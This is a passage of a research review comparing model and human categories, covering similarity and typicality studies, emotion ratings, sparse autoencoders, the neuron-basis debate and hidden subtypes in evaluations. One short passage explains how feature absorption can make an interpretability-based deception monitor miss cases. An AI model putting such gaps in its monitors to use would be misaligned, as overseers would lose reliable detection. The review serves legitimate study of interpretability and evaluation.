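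On 1,000 pairs of words, this measure correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.70 for the smallest model and 0.79 for the largest. Agreement between people was 0.84. The more usual measure, the similarity of the two words' representations in the last layer, never correlated above 0.25 in the same models. *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina et al., 2026), the final version of the study, reports that the expert neurons match the level of agreement between people, and that the method does better than representations of whole sentences and the features found by sparse autoencoders.

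These small models agreed well with people, while the much larger ones in Shani and colleagues' study agreed poorly on typicality, largely because the two studies tested different things. The word pairs came from many domains, so a model could score well by capturing broad differences in meaning, just as the eight-item example scored well without any of the finer pairs. Typicality concerns differences within one category. Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge that their test may be too easy to reveal differences between models, since even the smallest one did well.

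The studies also weighted the models' internal activity differently. The distance between two representations depends on every number in them, including many unrelated to the concept. Selecting expert neurons removes much of that irrelevant activity, and using hundreds of sentences averages out the effects of any one context. The large gap between the two measures within the same Pythia models suggests that the models contained information about similarity that the simple distances did not capture.

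Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that concepts such as "dog" and "cat" shared more experts with each other than either did with "animal", which may help explain the weak typicality scores. Closeness to a category's name may therefore be a poor measure of typicality, perhaps because people use words like "animal" differently from words like "dog".

The hierarchy was still visible in the neurons. Of the expert neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42 percent were also experts on "animal". Across ten such domains, the figure ranged from 32 percent for occupations to 76 percent for sports. It was at most 15 percent when the researchers paired broad terms with the wrong members.

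Some of the agreement may come from the test sentences, which were written by another language model, Mistral 7B. A sentence about cats may also mention dogs, so two related concepts could share experts because their sentences contain the same words. The sentences alone don't explain the result, because the correlation was not significant at the start of Pythia's training. A comparison with simple word counts would show how much the sentences contribute.

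### Naming things at each level

People name most everyday objects at the basic level. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested whether two small vision-language models do the same. They showed each model 28,250 photographs from 565 everyday categories, asked for a description of each "in minimal words" and checked whether the description contained the category's name. Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) used the name for 60 percent of the photographs, and Molmo 7B-D used it for 52 percent.

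Sawyer and colleagues treat any share of basic names above 50 percent as a human-like preference for the basic level. This is a generous standard, because the students in Rosch and colleagues' experiment used basic names almost every time. Word matching can give wrong results in both directions. It counts "kitchen chair" as a basic name because it contains "chair", but it doesn't count a synonym of the expected word. It also treats a wrong identification as a broader or narrower name.

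Sawyer and colleagues then had the models state what an expert on the object is called, claim to be one and describe the picture again. The use of basic names fell to 54 percent for Llama and 49 percent for Molmo. Tanaka and Taylor's dog and bird experts shifted in the same direction, but much more. Part of the models' shift may be an artifact, because answers were limited to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the claim to expertise used up some of them.

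Pedrotti and colleagues studied categories below the basic level by having 365 Italian speakers list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and pasta. They kept the 1,696 answers given by at least a tenth of the people asked. Dogs and pasta each had 31 of these answers, while sunflowers had one. Eight models with up to 70 billion parameters, the newest from 2024, then did the same task.

Many of the kinds the models listed do not seem to exist. Pedrotti and colleagues looked up each answer in a large collection of Italian web text and counted it as valid if it appeared at least once. By that test, 82 percent of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B were valid, compared with about half of those from Mistral 7B. Validity averaged 85 percent for foods and 52 percent for plants. Plants were also the category for which people gave the fewest common answers.

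The invented answers tended to extend real names. Italian has names for the red fir and the Douglas fir, and Llama added a "red California fir". The model may have no way to distinguish a red California fir from other firs, so counting the words it can produce could overstate how finely it divides plants. Overall, Pedrotti and colleagues found low agreement between models and people at this level, with large differences between domains.

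Models can also fail at broad categories. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *Vision LLMs Are Bad at Hierarchical Visual Understanding, and LLMs Are the Bottleneck*, tested open models on about a million four-choice questions based on pictures and established taxonomies. A model could identify an anemone fish but fail to identify it as a vertebrate. They traced much of the problem to the language part of the models, which often lacked knowledge of the taxonomy. "Vertebrate" is a scientific category that many people rarely use, so such errors do not necessarily show a mismatch with everyday human categories.

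### Sharper boundaries between emotions

The evidence so far comes from older models and mostly concerns concrete things. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tests more recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on emotions. The researchers took examples from a 1985 psychology study, used GPT-4o to expand the set, and had people check and edit the results, which produced 270 short scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each scenario gave the reader a situation to imagine and named the emotion felt. Eight models and 72 people in the United States rated the scenarios from 1 to 11 on 17 questions, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took.

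Each scenario is then a point with 17 coordinates, and each emotion is a cloud of points. In every model, the clouds for different emotions were further apart than in the human data, and the points within each cloud were closer together. A simple classifier that predicted the emotion from the ratings scored 0.26 on human ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models' ratings, where 1 is perfect. GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash separated the emotions most sharply, so newer models were not closer to people in this domain.

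Noise in the human ratings might explain the difference, because it spreads out the points within an emotion and makes the emotions harder to tell apart. Each person rated only 30 scenarios, and each human point is the average of about 3.7 people's ratings. The reliability of these averages was 0.44, so over half of their variation came from who happened to rate a scenario rather than from the scenario itself. By a standard formula, raising the reliability to 0.9 would take about 42 raters per scenario.

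The researchers report that the differences remained when they controlled for sampling noise. They also found that people differed from one another in consistent ways, so some of the variation reflects real disagreement. But the study combines data from many people into one set of points, so it cannot show how sharply any one person divides emotions, which makes the size of the gap less certain than its direction.

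People's ratings distinguish between situations that cause the same emotion, such as guilt, more than the models' ratings do. This is a difference within the 15 emotion categories rather than a split or merge of them, because the instructions fixed the categories for everyone. If the models also distinguish less between situations when giving advice, they may treat one person's guilt too much like another's.

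When the researchers left the emotion's name out of the question, the models' divisions became less sharp but were still sharper than people's, even for scenarios in which the model had identified the intended emotion. Telling the models to answer as people of different nationalities made almost no difference. Giving them personality traits reduced the sharpness, but the traits that reduced it most also moved the ratings further from people's.

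Snapshots of Olmo 3 7B from different stages of training all showed little variation within each emotion. The separation between emotions increased most during a middle stage with a lot of reasoning-heavy text, and later training to follow instructions and preferences changed it little.

### The same concept in different tasks

All of these tests assume that a model has a single set of categories. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) questioned this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They used three kinds of data to estimate how people and models relate a set of things to one another: the features they attribute to each thing, their choices about which of two things is more like a third, and their direct ratings of similarity. The three methods gave much the same structure for people, including people from different cultures. For the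 models of that time, each method gave a structure fairly similar to the human one, but the structures differed more from one another than people's did. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite another 2023 study, in which GPT-3's agreement with people depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question.

The emotion study includes a related test on current models, with the opposite result. The researchers asked people and models which of the 17 questions best distinguish two emotions, such as guilt and shame, and compared the answers with the differences in their actual ratings. The correlation between stated and actual distinctions was up to 0.55 for the models, with Gemini 3.7 Flash the highest, but only 0.06 for people.

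This doesn't show that models now have more consistent concepts than people do. The human figure combines answers from different people, so it can be low even if each person is consistent. People may also tell emotions apart consistently but be bad at explaining how they do it. The two formats are also similar, since both use the same 17 questions, whereas listing features and judging similarity are quite different tasks. Repeating the 2023 experiment with current models would test more directly whether the old inconsistency has gone.

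People regroup things when their purpose changes, so a model that groups things differently across tasks is not necessarily at fault. The difference is a fault only when people given the same tasks keep to one grouping.

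## What counts as one concept inside a network

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose categories such as birds or guilt in advance and checked whether a model had them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, would like to find the categories by examining the network instead. To do so, they have to decide what counts as one concept. A network may have its own level of granularity that a good enough tool would find, or the granularity may come from the tool.

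The simplest unit to try is the neuron, which combines its inputs into a single number. Many researchers gave up on neurons because so many appeared polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from its best-known explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature its own direction in the space of representations, nearly at right angles to the others. Each neuron then helps represent many features, and researchers have to separate these features before they can interpret any of them.

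### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for the untangling is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes the network's activity at one point, a list of numbers x, and turns it into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The tables of weights W and the offsets b are what the SAE learns. The function σ, in its common form, replaces negative values with zero. Each entry in f has its own direction in the space of representations, and the rebuilt activity x̂ is the sum of the directions of the active entries, each multiplied by how active it is. Training minimizes

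L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty that grows with the activity in f, often the sum of its entries, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions add a term that reactivates entries that have stopped being active. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and name the entry accordingly, such as "starts with S".

This loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries and has no term that refers to concepts. Researchers hope that the description of the activity with the lowest loss is also the one the network uses. They choose the length of the dictionary and the value of λ before training. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives three criteria for success. The units would be unique, meaning that no other list did equally well; complete,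 meaning that the list left nothing out; and atomic, meaning that no unit broke down into smaller ones.

### Larger dictionaries split features

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same network, one entry often becomes several. Leask and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, became three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B that had two entries for words beginning with L, one for capital L and one for lowercase. Chanin and colleagues see no great harm in this split, since both entries are easy to identify and either level of detail may suit some purpose.

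Dictionary size affects comparisons with people. If M is the set of categories that a dictionary's entries mark and P is the set of people's categories, a larger dictionary can raise H(M|P), the number of bits in M that P does not account for, even though the network has not changed.

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary only divides a smaller one's entries more finely or also contains information the smaller one lacks. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and compared two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Their method, stitching, adds an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the entry contributes information the smaller dictionary missed. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which is now counted twice, so the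 researchers replace the smaller dictionary's overlapping entries with the larger one's.

They found many new entries and many overlapping ones. They added the new entries and swapped the overlapping ones, going from 768 entries to 12,288 in four stages, and both steps improved the reconstruction on average. A small dictionary is therefore coarse in some places and incomplete in others. A researcher who finds no entry for a particular chemical element can't tell from the dictionary alone whether the concept is missing from the network or only from the dictionary.

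Whether an entry counts as finer or new also depends on a similarity threshold. Testing every combination of entries would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. An entry counted as new if its closest match in the smaller dictionary scored below 0.7 for GPT-2 or below 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both thresholds after looking at the data.

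### One active entry is cheaper than two

Some entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several entries in the smaller one, which simple splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with colored shapes. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A six-entry dictionary, with one entry for each color and each shape, describes a blue square with two active entries, while a nine-entry dictionary, with one entry for each combination, uses only one.

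The loss is lower for the nine-entry dictionary, although both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly. If every direction has length 1, and the directions for blue and square are at right angles, the six-entry dictionary represents a blue square with two entries at strength 1, so its penalty is 2λ. The nine-entry dictionary reproduces the same activity with a single combined entry at strength √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ.

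The choice of dictionary changes the result of a comparison with people, even when the network activity is the same. Suppose all nine combinations are equally common and people sort them by color alone. The three color entries of the smaller dictionary match people's categories exactly, so H(M|P) is 0. If the nine combinations are used as the model's categories instead, H(M|P) is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

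An SAE's dictionary needs only 200 entries to represent a hundred colors and a hundred shapes separately, but 10,000 to represent every combination of them. A dictionary of limited size can't cover every combination, and entries for combinations are most useful when those combinations are common. The dictionary should therefore have the finest categories for whatever was common in the text the SAE was trained on, whether or not the network itself divides those things more finely.

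To look for combinations in real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's entries. It breaks each direction into a few simpler ones that resemble the entries of smaller dictionaries. An entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that the entries of large dictionaries are often not atomic, that a larger dictionary is unlikely to produce a canonical list, and that researchers should pick the size that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

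The meta-SAE shows that the Einstein entry can be described in simpler terms, but it does not test whether the network treats Einstein as more than the sum of those parts. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" fit Max Planck just as well, and a model that correctly attributes relativity to Einstein has to distinguish the two. Even when a direction is close to a sum of simpler ones, later layers can still respond to it in a special way.

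### Absorption leaves holes in general categories

The penalty on active entries has a worse effect when one category lies inside another. Chanin and colleagues showed this with a made-up network of four features, each with its own direction. The first was present 25 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one change, so that the second feature occurred only with the first, as "beagle" occurs only with "dog".

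The entry for the general feature now switched off whenever the specific feature was present. The specific entry's direction had become the sum of both features, so one active entry could represent both and the reconstruction stayed perfect. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and prove that it lowers the loss in this setup. In the example, the general entry misses 5 of every 25 cases, with no sign that anything is wrong.

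They looked for the same thing in Gemma-2-2B by testing whether SAE entries track the first letter of a word, a task where the right answer is always known. One entry seemed to stand for "starts with S". It had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means the entry is active on every S-word and on nothing else. But it was inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe trained on the same activity detected its first letter. A different entry, for the word "short" itself, was active instead.

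Chanin and colleagues then checked which entry the model's answer depended on. The "short" entry points about a fifth as much in the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main entry does, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other entry did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the entry's direction, switching the entry off no longer had a significant effect.

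The network therefore groups "short" with the other S-words, and only the dictionary's entry leaves it out. A researcher who mistook that entry for the network's category would report a category the network does not have, "starts with S but isn't *short*". Chanin and colleagues warn that this makes SAE entries unreliable for detecting things such as deception. An entry that appears to track deceptive text in general may fail to activate on some deceptive text, such as forged invoices, because a more specific entry activates instead. A monitoring tool that checks only the general entry would miss those cases.

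Changing the settings doesn't solve the problem. When an SAE allows few active entries, its first-letter entries are usually right when active but miss many words. Allowing more active entries reduces the misses, but the first-letter entries are then also active on the wrong words. Across the published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, no SAE entry did as well as a probe. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and their own for two other small models.

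Everyday human categories are nested, which is the condition that causes absorption. An entry for "dog" would miss the breeds that have entries of their own, which are probably the common ones. People, by contrast, are less sure about the unusual members of a category.

A readable dictionary doesn't prove that the network contains those categories, either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that SAEs, probes and several other tools can give plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do with any estimate.

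### The return to neurons

These problems encouraged some researchers to look again at the network's own parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons describe its activity as sparsely as SAEs do, and using them doesn't require training a second network. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) went much further, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread the evidence that turned the field away from neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence.

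The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had studied such neurons mainly by having a program generate the picture that excited each one most. InceptionV1's training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that these pictures picked up stray whiskers and fur, according to the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Cammarata's team made the program excite the neuron more as real photographs do, and also examined what pushes its activity below zero. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

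On this reading, the neuron has a category, but it doesn't match human ones. It groups some animals with some vehicles and separates pointed faces from round ones. Unlike an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars, "V shape" gives a reason to expect a response to flames. Still, as Murphy and Medin pointed out about human categories, any two things are alike in countless respects, so a researcher can nearly always find some property shared by the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron. The new reading is convincing to the extent that it predicts the neuron's response to pictures the researcher didn't use to form it.

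Cammarata also explains why a neuron can appear to mix unrelated things. During training, a neuron that detects one thing also starts responding to related things, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but "iy" and "do it yourself" are connected only through "diy". Someone who knows this history might say the neuron detects one concept, even though anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

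### Smaller networks have broader neurons

If superposition is right, a network with too few neurons should pack unrelated things into each one. Cammarata tested this with updated versions of InceptionV1. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, had already made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the small networks, while different neurons responded to different kinds in the large ones. The small networks' neurons were coarse, but Cammarata judged that they were not arbitrary.

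高 describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle, and two neurons for round things replaced a more varied set. The layer resembles a language with few color words, each covering a wide range of neighboring colors. 高 also reports that SAE features were several times broader than the original neurons. SAE features are usually expected to be narrower than neurons, though their breadth varies with the size of the dictionary.

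Network size therefore appears to affect how finely neurons divide categories, as do the training labels in image models. But a layer with broad neurons can still make fine distinctions. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, and a later layer can use the whole pattern. If one neuron responds strongly to steep curves and weakly to shallow ones, and another does the reverse, the two together separate angles that neither separates cleanly alone. To show that the small network as a whole divides curves more coarsely, researchers would have to test whether it confuses angles that the large one tells apart.

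The test also used a layer that mostly detects related shapes, where sensible ways of combining detectors are easy to find. Layers that handle thousands of unrelated things would be a harder test of the idea.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

For language models, Cammarata offers estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles", because they can represent different things. About 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Roughly 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

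Cammarata says the estimates depend on how researchers count. One choice is how weak an activation has to be before they ignore it. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another choice is whether to look at the text before a word or after it. An automated tool attributed some unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Researchers also have to decide what counts as one thing. Suppose a neuron responds equally to an English idiom and its French equivalent. Someone who sorts phrases only by meaning would count one category, giving an H(P|M) of 0, while sorting by language as well would mean the neuron merges two categories and H(P|M) is 1 bit.

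Cammarata thinks this last question matters little compared with why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for someone studying how networks learn. But for someone comparing how finely networks and people divide things into categories, the definition of "one thing" determines the answer, because a figure of 90 percent measures how often a rater found a single description that fits, and that description can be as narrow as "Titanic" or as broad as "ships".

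The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reduces this problem by looking at what a neuron does in the network. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then used these connections to group the neuron's activations into what they call modes. Two texts with nothing obvious in common belong to the same mode if the network processes them through the same connections. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

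They also tested how well short written descriptions capture a neuron:

- A judge model that had only the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- When they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, they recovered 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- Text written from the descriptions excited neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

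The first result is weak evidence about granularity. Random text seldom mentions anything close to a neuron's subject, so for a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "western American states" would do nearly as well as "Colorado". The test has the same weakness as an odd-one-out question about a beagle, a poodle and a teapot, which can be answered without telling the two dogs apart. A test that required telling Colorado from Utah would be harder and more informative. The replacement test is stricter, because wrong values don't repair the damage, but it covers only strong activations.

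### Inputs and outputs can have different grain

Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship program measure neurons by what they contribute to the model's answer. In a language model, a neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by how active the neuron is, to the model's running state. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) translated these lists into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

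This neuron responds to text about both computer security and the Bible, but it has one simple effect on the network's output. Whether it represents one concept or two therefore depends on whether a researcher looks at its inputs or its output, and neither answer is wrong. Similarly, a person might enter "bank" once in a spelling list but twice in a dictionary, because the word has one spelling and two meanings.

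Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron whose positive and negative activity mean unrelated things would not count, because it never contributes both at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

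The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. It selects neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or searching for similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods.

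One would expect the gap in detection if "harmful text" is a human category that no small set of neurons matches exactly. A trained classifier can weight the network's activity to match the labels, whereas what each neuron responds to is already fixed. But labels would help even if the categories matched, by correcting for noise and for a poor choice of neurons, so the size of the gap doesn't measure the mismatch.

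### What the critics say

The essay drew both praise and skepticism. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes the critics' main points from an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the stitching study, finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

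Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent are compatible, because someone can know what most of a model's neurons respond to without knowing how those neurons combine to write a working program. Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations matter, and that some readers have taken the claims too far.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) also studied combinations, by replicating work by Tigges and colleagues. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they studied in a single model, which raised its loss (how far off its predictions are) by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep active for every token. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3,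 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million; 27 billion | 14,000; 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion; 14 billion | 31,000; 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion; 7 billion | 45,000; 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion; 8 billion | 121,000; 170,000 |

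These numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function. Larger models may need more neurons because each has a narrower function, as the InceptionV1 experiments suggest. But the numbers also show that a network can be hard to understand even when each of its parts is understandable, since no one can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one word.

The replication also raises a doubt about where Goodfire measured. Goodfire's model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. In two other models of this kind, the neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective. The replication did not yet include this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of group depends much less on the token itself,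 or a test of the 90 percent estimate.

Older evidence against using neurons as the unit comes from AlexNet, an early image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares its neurons with its principal components (the main directions in which its activations vary) and finds that the components give more complete and more understandable explanations. Cammarata might answer that old designs are at fault, as with InceptionV1. But then neurons would be a good unit only for some networks.

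### Grain without a dictionary

Some newer tools don't use fixed units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a network's activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. The description can be as coarse as "a dog" or as fine as "a beagle on a lead", but a distinction that people have no words for must be paraphrased or lost. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to break whole models down into components, but now puts more of its effort into immediate safety work and into studying models at different levels of abstraction.

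The number of concepts in a network depends on the tool used to count them. Six entries and nine entries can describe the same colored shapes perfectly, so neither number is the correct one without a further requirement, such as matching what later layers respond to. The breadth of a single unit is also ambiguous, since the neuron for "John" is broad or narrow depending on whether one looks at its inputs or its output.

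It is easier to establish whether a network separates two particular cases than what counts as one concept inside it. Gemma-2-2B treats "short" as an S-word, according to evidence from the model's spelling, a probe and switching parts off, even though the SAE dictionary's entry for S-words missed it. Comparisons between networks can also hold up when the tool stays the same, so the finding that smaller image networks have broader neurons does not depend on neurons being the true units. That finding would be stronger if SAEs or tests of behavior gave the same result. Human categories often don't correspond to one unit, whichever kind of unit researchers choose. In both Chanin and colleagues' study and Shone and Dunlap's, the single units that researchers picked out usually detected a human category less well than a classifier trained on labels.

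Researchers can also define sameness without a dictionary, by counting two cases as the same for a task if replacing the network's internal activity on one with its activity on the other leaves the answer unchanged. "Short" and "sun" should be interchangeable for naming first letters, but not for completing a sentence about height. Researchers still have to choose the task, the layer and how large a change in the answer to ignore. The swap can also mislead if it produces a mixture of activity that never occurs in ordinary use.

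Even this test may not yield a definite number of categories. If small changes don't count, case A can be interchangeable with B, and B with C, while A and C differ noticeably, just as neighboring color chips can look identical in a row from green to blue. The test then shows which pairs of cases the network treats alike for that task, and a researcher who wants separate categories has to decide where to draw the boundaries.

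## When a model separates what people treat as one category

A model may represent two cases differently and still respond to both in the same way. If its behavior depends on a distinction that people don't make, tests can mislead, because people choose test cases and count failures by their own categories.

### How a good average can fail

Testers draw cases from a human category, such as questions about medicines, and report one failure rate for it. But the model's behavior can depend on a finer distinction within that category, and the mix of finer kinds in real use can differ from the mix in the test. When both are true, the failure rate in use may be far from the reported rate.

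Suppose one subtype makes up 1 percent of the test cases, and the model fails on 60 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.7 percent. If the subtype later makes up 20 percent of use, the rate rises to 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 12.1 percent, even though the model has not changed and people would still describe all the cases as questions about medicines.

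In general, if s is the subtype's share of the cases and f is a failure rate,

change in overall failure rate = (s_use − s_test) · (f_subtype − f_rest)

In the example, the change is 0.19 × 59.9, or about 11.4 percentage points. It is zero if the mix stays the same or if the model fails equally often on both kinds. A larger test with the same mix would only measure the 0.7 percent failure rate more precisely. A small test may miss the subtype, since 100 cases drawn at random have a 37 percent chance of including none of it.

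The mix of conversations doesn't always change much from one model to the next. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model and had the next model write the next reply. When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

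They also measured how much of the forecasting error came from changes in what people were asking. For GPT-5.4, those changes alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. So the mix of conversations was fairly stable from one release of a product to the next, but it could change much more if a hospital adopted a model that its developer had tested on general chat.

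### A hidden subtype in chest X-rays

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a medical case that closely fits the argument. It examines a model that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random case with the condition a higher score than a random case without it, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

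A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. In the test set, 80 percent of the collapsed-lung cases had a drain, but patients who haven't been treated yet most need a diagnosis.

Radiologists can easily see a drain, but the label didn't record it, so the test combined two kinds of case that a doctor would distinguish. The scores don't prove that the model was detecting the drain, since the treated cases may also have been easier or more accurately labeled. Editing the drains out of the pictures would test whether it was.

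Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such subtypes automatically, by clustering the model's representations of cases with the same label and comparing error rates. Among cases of collapsed lung, 84 percent of those in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17 percent in the high-error cluster. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subtypes. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) uses similar clusters to train a second model to perform as well as possible on its worst cluster. Both methods work only if the first model's representations already separate the subtypes.

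### Patterns that people do not see

Some of the differences a model responds to are much harder for people to notice than a chest drain. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. In an image, the change can be too small for people to see. Rane and colleagues write that these examples were for years the standard illustration of machine intelligence going wrong.

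Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that these invisible alterations contain patterns that go with particular classes in natural pictures. They changed photographs slightly so that a classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled the photographs with those classes. To a person, the resulting collection was full of mislabeled pictures, such as dogs labeled as ships. A new network trained only on this collection still classified about 63 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, in a task with ten classes.

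A network that uses such patterns splits the human category of dog pictures into those with the usual dog patterns and those without. In natural photographs the patterns and the visible shapes nearly always agree, so an ordinary test rarely reveals the split. An attacker can create images in which they always disagree.

Reznik and colleagues' pictures showed that classifiers' boundaries are still far from human ones after adversarial training. Current image models also represent much that people find hard to see, including most of the least widely shared dimensions in Mahner and colleagues' comparison. That study did not test whether the models' answers depend on those dimensions.

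### The same meaning in another dialect

Dialect can affect how language models judge people even when the meaning of the text stays the same. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which people hear speakers of different dialects and judge their character. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English or standard American English and asked for judgments about the writers. The prompts never mentioned race, and in one version the two texts were translations of each other.

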